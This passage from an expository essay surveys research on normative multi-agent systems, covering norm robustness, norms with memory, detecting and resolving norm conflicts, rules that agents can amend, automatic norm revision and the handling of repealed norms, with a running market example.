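A second printer would help more. Agents *a* and *b* would no longer compete for anything, so only the scanners would be scarce, and the norm would work as long as at most one of *b*, *c* and *d* defected. The norm would then be 1-robust, and the probability that it works would rise to about 0.993. To reach that probability with one printer, the operator would have to raise each agent's compliance from 95% to about 99.6%.

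For larger systems, a designer would leave the checking to a program. In *On the Logic of Normative Systems*, Ågotnes, van der Hoek and colleagues (2007) found that the time needed ranges from polynomial to exponential, depending on the question and partly on whether the designer has already specified the norms that the formula mentions.

### Norms that depend on earlier events

In the models above, whether a transition is forbidden depends only on the current state. Huang, Ruan and colleagues (2016), in *Normative Multiagent Systems*, show that this is sometimes not enough. Suppose that a producer makes one item per round and two customers both want it. For the state in which both are waiting, a designer has three options:

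- Forbid the producer to serve customer 1.
- Forbid the producer to serve customer 2.
- Leave the choice to the producer.

Either prohibition permanently excludes one customer, because the same rule applies whenever the same state recurs. If the producer is free to choose, it could serve the same customer every time. So no fixed rule guarantees that both customers eventually get their item.

Huang and colleagues solve this by giving the norms a memory, which they call a normative state. It might record whose turn it is, so that the producer must serve customer 1 in one round and customer 2 in the next. It could also hold a queue of requests. Either way, every request eventually succeeds.

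The added memory makes it harder to find a suitable norm. The problem is NP-complete for fixed norms, but Huang and colleagues prove that it is EXPTIME-complete for norms with a memory, so any method takes exponential time in the worst case. They regard this as encouraging because it implies that the memory never needs more than an exponential number of states, though that bound is of little help to the designer of a large system.

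One could also put the memory into the description of the system. If the state recorded which customer the producer served last, a fixed rule would be enough. The payment norm works this way, since our description of the market includes the round number and whether the buyer has paid. In either case, somebody has to keep the record, and a customer who can't see it can predict that its turn will come but not when.

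### What a newcomer can work out

Huang and colleagues also study a newcomer who doesn't know which norms are in force. Earlier we saw agents that learn norms by watching others and adjusting probabilities. Here the newcomer has a list of possible normative systems, observes only part of each state, and must become certain which system on the list is the actual one. They distinguish two questions:

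- Will the newcomer find out eventually, whatever it does?
- Is there at least some way for it to find out?

If the answer to the first question is yes, so is the answer to the second, but the first is much easier to check. A program can answer it in polynomial time by searching for two endless runs, under different norms, that look the same to the newcomer. To answer the second, the program has to keep track of every run that fits what the newcomer has seen so far. This problem is PSPACE-complete, so most computer scientists believe that no polynomial-time algorithm can solve it.

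In their example, a newcomer joins a crowd of customers who all want the same goods from one producer. The producer either serves them in a fixed rotation or keeps a queue. If everyone asks again as soon as they are served, both systems produce the same order of service, and the newcomer can never tell them apart. If the newcomer can cancel a request and make it again, it can find out which system is in use, because cancelling sends it to the back of a queue but doesn't change its place in a rotation. It still has to think of trying this, so the answer to the second question is now yes, but the answer to the first is still no. If the rotation instead moved on by two customers at a time, the newcomer would find out whatever it did.

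A newcomer that never cancels a request has little need to know the difference, since it can predict its turn equally well under both systems. The more serious limitation is that everyone else in the model obeys the norms perfectly. If the producer sometimes served people out of turn, an unexpected event would no longer rule out any of the systems on the list. Huang and colleagues leave breakable norms to future work.

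### Replacing the agents

The results above are all about models. Marsden, Collecutt and Marsden (2026), in *Where Reliability Lives*, ran experiments to find out which properties of an agent system depend on the agents and which depend on the rules and records around them. Their system is a simulated mining settlement called Copperhollow, whose inhabitants have duties such as drawing water and hauling ore. When an inhabitant attempts an action, a ledger checks it against the state of the simulated world, then either records it in a permanent history or refuses it with a reason. Invalid actions are thus regimented, but the inhabitants can still neglect their duties.

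Before the experiments, Marsden and colleagues listed five properties that they expected the ledger to secure:

1. There is a single accepted history.
2. The ledger gives a reason for every refusal of an invalid action.
3. An agent's duties can be recovered from the ledger alone.
4. The ledger never accepts the same work twice.
5. The ledger never accepts a false claim that somebody has completed a duty.

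They then left the ledger alone and interfered with the agents. The original inhabitants were hand-written programs that store beliefs and act on them.

| Change to the agents | Effect on their behaviour |
|---|---|
| No filter on which observations become beliefs | Beliefs rose from 817 to 44,021 on average, and accepted actions fell from 16.7 to 5.7 per run |
| Stopped in the middle of a task and restarted ten game-minutes later | First accepted action 20 game-minutes after the stop |
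| All replaced by a language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 321 to 429 accepted actions in a quiet run, compared with 16 to 18 before |
| False testimony about goods that did not exist | 837 to 961 futile attempts per run by agents set to trust the source, and none by agents set to distrust it |

All five properties held in every run. Other behaviour varied widely, and the original programs sometimes did worse than the language model. They made about 41 attempts per run to use a resource that someone else had reserved, while the language model made between one and three.

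Marsden and colleagues anticipate the objection that a ledger built to refuse invalid actions will of course not accept any. They answer that databases are built to preserve consistency, and people still test whether they do so under load. This answer is fair for the properties that were tested under load. For example, the ledger refused all 5,455 attempts that agents made because of the false testimony. The answer is weaker for false claims of completion, because the language model reported completing a duty 2,581 times and was right every time, so the ledger never had to reject such a claim.

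In another set of experiments, they kept the original agents and changed the rules of evidence for a tribunal that investigates collapses in the mine. One added rule required each warning sign to also record the reading it had replaced, so the tribunal could tell a sudden change from a long-standing problem. In 107 cases of sabotage, this reduced false accusations from 44 to 4 and raised correct findings from 35 to 75. An agent's risk of wrongful blame therefore depended heavily on the rules.

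The evidence comes from one simulated world and one language model, with only three runs for each condition in which Marsden and colleagues changed the agents. They haven't released the software, so others can't yet repeat the experiments. They also point out that no agent had any incentive to look for a way round the ledger. The results don't show how well the ledger would work against an agent that had such an incentive.

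The results suggest that a market operator can predict some things from its own software, whoever the buyer is. For example, it can expect the software never to count one transfer towards two debts, and to keep the debt on record if the buyer's program crashes. It cannot predict in this way whether the buyer will pay. In Copperhollow, the inhabitants failed the weekly check on whether they had drawn enough water even in the control runs, where their programs were intact.

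### When nobody knows who will comply

A sceptic could say that most of this doesn't help the operator, because knowing that the seller receives 50 if the buyer complies is of little use without knowing whether the buyer will comply. Ågotnes and colleagues themselves call compliance one of the most important and most ignored issues for normative systems.

A prediction often needs less than full compliance. The operator of the trains has to consider only the eastbound one, and the owner of the printer should watch *a* and *b* most closely. Some predictions don't require the buyer to comply at all. Bench-Capon models sanctions by adding states and transitions for them, as well as an agent that imposes them. If the market's operator detects every default and always collects the fine, every run contains either a payment of 50 by the end of round 3 or a fine of 60. This prediction depends on the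 buyer having enough money and on the operator's own conduct, which the operator knows more about than the buyer's.

The operator can also measure compliance. Suppose that 95 of the last 100 buyers paid. If buyers act independently, the true rate is probably between about 0.89 and 0.98, so the operator can expect between 89 and 98 payments, on average, from the next 100 buyers. That is good enough for most budgets. But the probability that the next ten buyers all pay could be anywhere from 0.31 to 0.82, so the operator can tell very little from the same data about whether a plan that needs all ten payments will succeed.

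A measured compliance rate also applies only to the conditions in which it was measured. Compliance changed sharply with the wording of the prompt in the purchasing test, and with enforcement in the Cournot market. An operator who changes the fine or the wording of a rule has to measure compliance again.

Predicting violations also requires knowing why agents disobey. Ågotnes and colleagues mention agents that never received the rules because a message failed, agents that see no benefit in complying, and agents that behave irrationally, such as a computer virus. Lost messages may cause a fairly steady number of violations, but a buyer that defaults for profit will do so more often when the price of lemons rises. An operator who only counts defaults cannot distinguish these causes and may rely on a rate that is about to change. *Disobedience in Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (Slavkovik, Yu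 and colleagues, 2026) proposes an architecture that assesses the type of disobedience separately from monitoring behaviour.

An average rate is least useful against an agent looking for a weakness. In the printer example, the 0.90 assumes that *a* is no more likely to defect than any other agent, but someone who wanted to stop the others from working would choose to be *a*. Against such an agent, the operator should rely on the number of defectors the system can survive in the worst case, which is zero if there is one printer and one if there are two printers.

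## When norms conflict and when they change

The predictions above assume that an agent can obey all the norms at once and that the norms stay the same. Both assumptions can fail in a market where several people make the rules and circumstances change.

### Two norms about one transfer

Two norms conflict if both are in force and the agent cannot satisfy both. Suppose the seller delivers in round 0 and the buyer intends to pay in round 3. In round 2, the operator starts investigating the seller for dealing in stolen goods, and the investigation lasts until the end of round 6. A second norm forbids transfers to any seller under investigation. The buyer therefore breaks this ban if it pays in round 3 and misses the deadline if it doesn't.

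The conflict depends on timing. A buyer that paid in round 1 has obeyed both norms. If the investigation had ended before the deadline, a buyer that had not yet paid could have waited until it ended and then paid.

A buyer that weighs penalties would choose the cheaper violation. If breaking the ban costs 200 and defaulting costs 60, it will default. But the operator is then fining the buyer for something it could no longer avoid, and the default is not evidence that the buyer is unreliable.

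In *Normative conflict resolution in multi-agent systems*, Vasconcelos, Kollingbaum and Norman (2008) propose a method for finding and removing conflicts between norms. They define conflict broadly, including cases where one norm permits an action that another prohibits. Other researchers they cite call this an inconsistency rather than a conflict, because an agent does not have to act on a permission. An agent can avoid a violation by not acting, but if its plan relies on the permission, it needs to know whether the permission is valid.

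### Finding the overlap and removing it

In this method, each norm specifies agents and their roles, an action, any constraints on the details of the action, and the period in which the norm is active. A program compares two norms in three steps:

1. It looks for a way to fill in the variables that makes the agents, roles and actions of the two norms identical. Logicians call this unification.
2. It checks that the constraints of both norms can hold together.
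3. It checks that the two active periods overlap.

Suppose buyer 4 must transfer 50 to seller 7 between rounds 0 and 3, but no buyer may transfer any amount to seller 7 between rounds 2 and 6. The prohibition covers the required transfer because it applies to any buyer and any amount, and no constraint excludes buyer 4 or the amount 50. Both norms are active in rounds 2 and 3, so the program reports a conflict.

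To resolve the conflict, the program narrows one of the norms, which Vasconcelos and colleagues call curtailment. It takes each constraint of the norm it wants to preserve, negates it, and adds it to a separate copy of the other norm. If it narrows the ban, two useful copies remain:

- No buyer except buyer 4 may transfer anything to seller 7.
- No buyer may transfer any amount except 50 to seller 7.

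Together, these forbid everything the original ban did, except the one transfer that buyer 4 owes. If the program narrows the debt instead, it removes the debt entirely, because the ban covers every transfer that would pay it.

In the paper's main example, one norm requires an agent to deploy a sensor in the part of a grid where *X* is between 10 and 50 and *Y* is between 5 and 45. Another forbids this where *X* is between 5 and 60 and *Y* is between 15 and 40. The norms overlap where *X* is between 10 and 50 and *Y* is between 15 and 40. Removing the overlap from the prohibition leaves two strips, one where *X* is at least 5 but below 10 and one where *X* is above 50 but at most 60.

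This example shows that the test can be too sensitive. If the agent has to deploy the sensor at only one position, it can choose *Y* = 10 and obey both norms, so the exception was unnecessary. Vasconcelos and colleagues acknowledge that obligations normally require only some suitable value, but for simplicity they treat a norm as covering all values of its variables. The program would also report a conflict to a buyer that could still pay before the ban starts.

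Curtailment changes the constraints on a norm but not its active period, so if the program narrows the debt to nothing, the seller loses the 50 even if the investigation clears it in round 6. An operator could avoid this by adding a counts-as rule, under which a transfer to a holding account counts as payment during an investigation. The buyer can then obey both norms, and the seller gets the money if it is cleared.

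Some conflicts appear only when an action is broken down into the actions it involves. In a rescue scenario from the same paper, a commander must evacuate stranded workers, and another norm forbids helicopters to fly in bad weather. These norms mention different actions, so the basic test finds no conflict. The program also needs a rule that evacuating people involves gathering intelligence, flying a helicopter to the area and lifting them out. Once it replaces "evacuate" with these three actions, it finds the conflict over flying.

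The commander could make an exception to the flying ban or ask a partner team, whose helicopters can still fly, to help. The partner needs information that the commander is not allowed to share, so asking for help requires an exception to a different norm. Vasconcelos and colleagues intend the program to show people such options. This seems the right use for it, since the weather would be just as bad if the commander made an exception to the flying ban.

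The method can also require a lot of computation. If a new norm conflicts with *n* existing norms, each with *c* constraints, narrowing the new norm can produce up to *c*ⁿ copies. Ten existing norms with four constraints each could produce over a million. Narrowing the existing norms instead produces at most *n* × *c* copies, or 40 in this example. Vasconcelos and colleagues consider the worst case unlikely in practice and suggest capping the number of copies.

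Narrowing a norm preserves more of it than dropping it. Another approach is to represent the norms as a graph, link those that conflict, and use theories of argumentation to select a consistent set. Joyce (2025) develops such a method in *Policy-Adaptable Methods For Resolving Normative Conflicts Through Argumentation and Graph Colouring*, which aims to keep the most important and relevant norms.

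### Which norm should give way

Lawyers have three traditional principles for choosing between conflicting norms. *Lex superior* prefers the norm from the higher authority, *lex posterior* the more recent norm, and *lex specialis* the more specific one. Vasconcelos and colleagues let the designer write such principles as policies that specify which norm to narrow under which conditions. They formalise authority and recency but describe specificity only in words.

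Specificity resolves a conflict clearly if the scope of one norm lies inside that of the other. Kollingbaum, Vasconcelos and colleagues give an example with toy blocks in *Conflict Resolution in Norm-Regulated Environments via Unification and Constraints*. One norm forbids moving block *a* at all, and another permits moving it from block *r*. The permission is more specific, so it would create an exception to the prohibition. But specificity doesn't decide between the payment rule and the ban, because neither scope contains the other. The payment rule also covers many sellers who are not under investigation, and the ban also covers gifts and refunds.

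Even where all three principles apply, they can give different answers. Suppose the market has these two norms:

| | Ban on transfers | Duty to pay for fruit |
|---|---|---|
| Issued by | the operator | the manager of the fruit section |
| Issued in | January | March |
| Covers | all transfers to sellers under investigation | payments for fruit to sellers under investigation |

The operator ranks above the section manager, so authority favours the ban. Recency and specificity both favour the duty to pay.

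If a designer simply adds policies for authority and recency to the program, a new norm will always override an old one it conflicts with, even when the old norm comes from a higher authority. This is because the program looks for any policy under which the old norm should give way, and narrows the new norm only if it finds none. The policy on recency always favours the new norm, so the manager's duty would override the operator's ban. The designer can prevent this by restricting the policy on recency to norms from equal authorities.

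Putting authority first seems sensible, since otherwise any junior manager could undo the operator's rules by issuing a later or narrower one. The order of specificity and recency is less obvious. If specificity comes before recency, an old exception survives a new general rule, even one that the operator introduced to abolish such exceptions.

Norms can also work badly together without conflicting in this sense. *Run-time Norms Synthesis in Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Systems* (2021) describes two traffic norms, one requiring a car to stop at a junction if there is a car on its left and the other if there is a car on its right. Each norm prevents collisions, and a car can obey both, but together they can leave every car waiting forever. Comparing the texts of the two norms would not reveal this problem, because it arises from what happens when the cars obey them.

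### Who may change the norms

A designer who discovers such a deadlock could correct the norms before the system starts, as with the social laws of Shoham and Tennenholtz. But this requires knowing in detail which states the system can reach, and in an open system these change as agents come and go. *A Formal Specification of Dynamic Protocols for Open Agent Systems* (Artikis, 2010) mentions other reasons to change norms during a run, such as when many sensors in a network fail or when members are found to be manipulating a vote.

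The designer can make these changes, but may be slow to notice that they are needed. The agents may notice sooner, though each has its own interests. Software can respond quickly to whatever it measures. Artikis describes a proposal by Bou and colleagues in which special agents represent an electronic institution, observe its members and learn which norm changes serve the institution's goals.

Whoever decides on a change also has to get it to every part of the system. Artikis reports that Serban and Minsky studied systems in which many separate devices enforce the law. Since these can't all update at the same time, some devices apply the old law for a while as others apply the new one.

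### Rules that agents can amend

In Artikis's own example, agents share a processor, and a chair decides who may use it next. Agents can change three settings while the system runs:

- how the chair chooses the next user (four options, including first come, first served and random choice)
- how many times in a row the chair may choose the same agent (3, 6 or 9)
- whether users may run anything or only the kind of program they named in their request

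This gives 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 possible versions of the rules. To change the version, one agent must propose the change and another must second it. If nobody objects, the change takes effect. Otherwise, the agents debate it and then vote. They can also hold a higher-level vote on the majority that these votes require, but they can't change the rules of the higher-level vote.

Artikis limits the changes in two ways. Agents have no power to propose 3 of the 24 versions, which give priority to requests for a particular kind of program but then let the user run any other kind. Agents also have permission to propose a version only if it is close enough to the current one and its expected benefit to the system either reaches a set threshold or exceeds that of the current version. The designer measures distance by ranking the options for each setting.

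An example run with six voters shows how agents might get round these limits. Four of them are waiting for the processor, which is allocated first come, first served. Agents 3 and 5 were not first in the queue, so they would prefer a random choice. Changing the rule needs a 75% majority, so agent 3 first proposes lowering the threshold to a simple majority, and wins the higher-level vote by 5 to 1.

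Agent 5 then proposes the random choice. The rules forbid this proposal because its expected benefit is too low, but agent 5 still has the *power* to make it, so the proposal is valid. As a sanction, agent 5 loses its vote. The proposal passes by 3 to 2, and the chair gives the processor to agent 3, although agent 1 had asked first. Under the old majority requirement, the proposal would have failed even if agent 5 had kept its vote and the vote had been 4 to 2.

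Artikis wrote this run to illustrate the protocol, so it doesn't show how often real agents would behave this way. But losing one vote was a small penalty for agent 5, which shows that a limit on permission deters agents only as much as the sanction for breaking it. A designer who wants a firm limit should withhold the power to make the proposal, as Artikis did for the three inconsistent versions.

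The limit on distance applies to each change separately, so agents that may move by only one option at a time can still raise the maximum number of consecutive turns from 3 to 9 in two votes. Artikis suggests that a system might also restrict how often the rules can change or how many changes one agent can propose.

### Revision from records

Agents voting on norms may prefer those that suit themselves. *Reasoning about Norms Revision* proposes instead to revise norms according to whether obeying them helps the system meet its objectives. A monitor records when agents obey or violate each norm, the conditions at the time, and whether the system met its objectives. Another component then decides whether to replace the norms.

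The paper calls a revision a relaxation if the runs that violate the new norms are only some of those that violated the old ones, and a strengthening if the reverse is true. Any other revision is an alteration. The 15 km/h speed limit was a candidate for relaxation because cars that obeyed it missed the designer's target. In another example, the designer wants to limit noise, but cars often exceed 50 km/h and make the road too noisy. The designer could extend the speed limit to the surrounding area, allow only scooters, or raise the fine from €5 to €10,000.

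The paper's rule about deadlines needs correcting for the payment norm. According to the paper, a norm becomes more relaxed if its deadline condition holds in more states, because the norm can then end sooner. This is true of a prohibition, since an agent has to comply for less time. But an obligation to achieve something becomes stricter when its deadline comes earlier. For example, if the payment deadline arrives at the end of round 1 as well as round 3, a buyer that pays in round 2 is now late.

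Suppose the operator wants sellers to be able to restock by round 5. Sellers restocked in time in 810 of the 900 trades where the buyer paid on time, but in only 30 of the 100 where the buyer did not. This is evidence for keeping the payment rule, and perhaps for enforcing it more strictly. If sellers had also restocked in time in 90 of those 100 trades, the deadline would appear to make little difference to restocking, and the operator could consider extending it.

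But the operator should be careful with such comparisons. A flood might prevent buyers from paying and sellers from restocking, in which case a higher fine would help nobody. Trying the new rule on a random selection of trades first would be safer. *Reasoning about Norms Revision* assumes perfect monitoring and presents its ideas as preliminary, without experiments, so how well revision from records works in practice remains open.

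### Norms generated from collisions

Others have tested automatic revision in simulated traffic. In an early system by Morales, López-Sánchez and Esteva, a traffic authority watches a junction and generates new rules when it detects collisions or heavy traffic. *Automated Synthesis of Normative Systems*, by Morales, López-Sánchez and colleagues, presents IRON, which also removes and combines rules.

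A car in their example can observe the positions to its left, in front and to its right. Each norm links what the car observes to an action, such as stopping. IRON can begin without any norms, and repeats the following steps as the cars drive:

1. If there is a collision, it compares the situation just before with the collision itself and creates a norm to prevent similar ones. It bases the norm on solutions to similar cases.
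2. It updates its scores for the norms that applied, according to what happened when cars obeyed or violated them.
3. If a norm performs badly, IRON deactivates it or, if the norm combines several narrower ones, brings those back and checks each of them.
4. If several related norms perform well, it may replace them with one general norm.
5. It informs the cars of the current norms.

For example, one norm might require a car to stop if there are cars heading right in the positions to its left, in front of it and to its right. A second norm might require it to stop if the first two positions are the same but the one to its right is empty. IRON can combine these into one norm that leaves out the position on the right, so the cars have fewer rules to process.

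IRON scores each norm on effectiveness and necessity. Effectiveness measures how well obeying the norm prevents collisions, and necessity measures the extent to which violating it leads to collisions. Suppose a norm applies 100 times. Of the 60 cars that obey it, 57 avoid a collision, and of the 40 that don't, 10 collide. On the simplest measure, the norm's effectiveness is 57/60 = 0.95 and its necessity is 10/40 = 0.25. If the designer requires a necessity of at least 0.3, the norm is too restrictive, although it works well when cars obey it.

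IRON uses cars' violations of a norm to estimate whether the norm is necessary, so if every car obeyed, it could keep a pointless norm indefinitely. Morales and colleagues report that it finds effective norms even when up to 50% of the cars' decisions are violations.

A drawback of IRON is that it creates a norm only after a collision. This is harmless in a simulation and may be acceptable in a market where the "collision" is a late payment. For a real road, designers would want to generate the norms in a simulator first. IRON also needs someone to list the events to avoid. If the list contains collisions but not traffic jams, a norm that makes every car wait would score well on effectiveness.

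IRON doesn't account for whether the cars have any reason to obey its norms. Morales and Wooldridge (2017) address this with an evolutionary method, also tested in simulated traffic, which discards unsuccessful norms and aims for a set that is rational for agents to follow.

### Debts that outlast their norm

Changing a norm is harder if agents already have duties under it. Suppose the operator repeals the payment rule in round 2, when one buyer has paid, another still owes 50, and a third has paid a fine for an earlier default. There are at least three ways to treat them:

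| | Repeal for new trades only | Repeal that also cancels open duties | Annulment from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer that has paid | no change | no change | may reclaim the 50 |
| Buyer that still owes 50 | must pay by the end of round 3 | owes nothing | owes nothing |
| Buyer that has paid a fine | no change | no change | gets the fine back |

Artikis notes that Governatori and colleagues have formalised both removing a norm along with its past effects and removing it while leaving those effects in place. In Artikis's protocol, the designer can specify which effects remain when agents switch off a rule.

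Repeal of the payment rule should normally apply only to new trades. In existing trades, the seller has already handed over the goods in reliance on the rule, and cancelling the debt would let the buyer keep them without paying. Annulment is more appropriate if the norm should never have existed. For example, if the operator had fined buyers under a rule it had no authority to make, it would be fair to refund them.

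Removing a norm can also revive a duty that it had displaced, so Vasconcelos and colleagues keep a history of all the norms. To remove one, their program returns to the state before that norm was added and re-adds the later norms in order. This undoes any narrowing that the removed norm caused, though the computation required can again grow exponentially with the length of the history.

Suppose the ban on transfers reduced the buyer's debt to nothing in round 2, and the operator removes the ban in round 5. The program restores the debt with its original deadline, the end of round 3. Under the paper's definition of compliance, an obligation is violated if it expires without a matching action, so the buyer has now defaulted because it obeyed the ban. The operator should set a new deadline for the restored debt, such as three rounds after the ban ends.

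### How often to change

Even a fair change to a norm upsets plans that agents made under the old one. If the operator extends the payment deadline from round 3 to round 6, a seller that promised to pay its own supplier in round 4 may not have the money in time. The agents' owners also have to update their programs.

Suppose a better rule saves 2 per trade, but each of 100 owners must spend 30 to adapt to it. The change costs 3,000 and pays for itself after 1,500 trades. If the operator revises the rule every 1,000 trades, the market loses money on every revision, even though each new rule is better than the last. Frequent changes also make agents less willing to invest in plans that depend on the current rule.

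But never revising a norm can be just as harmful. If a speed limit makes every driver who obeys it late, it will do so every day, and drivers who know this may take other norms less seriously too. Predictability is also less useful when agents can only predict a bad result.

The limits in Artikis's protocol are one way to balance these drawbacks. A cap on distance makes a seller's plans less likely to become useless suddenly, and a minimum benefit rules out changes that aren't worth the disruption. Morales and colleagues include stability in their definition of the problem by requiring norms to stay above the effectiveness and necessity thresholds throughout a period. None of these sources measures how much a change disrupts the agents, so a designer has to estimate how strict such limits should be.

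For the market, I would announce each change in advance and apply it only to later deliveries. Old trades would stay under the old rules, unlike the transactions that the Ethereum fork reversed. This adds little work if payment is due within three rounds, since the operator has to run two sets of rules only until the last old debts and fines are settled. With ten-year leases, the operator would have to maintain the old rules for up to a decade, so there is a stronger case for changing some terms early and compensating those who relied on them.
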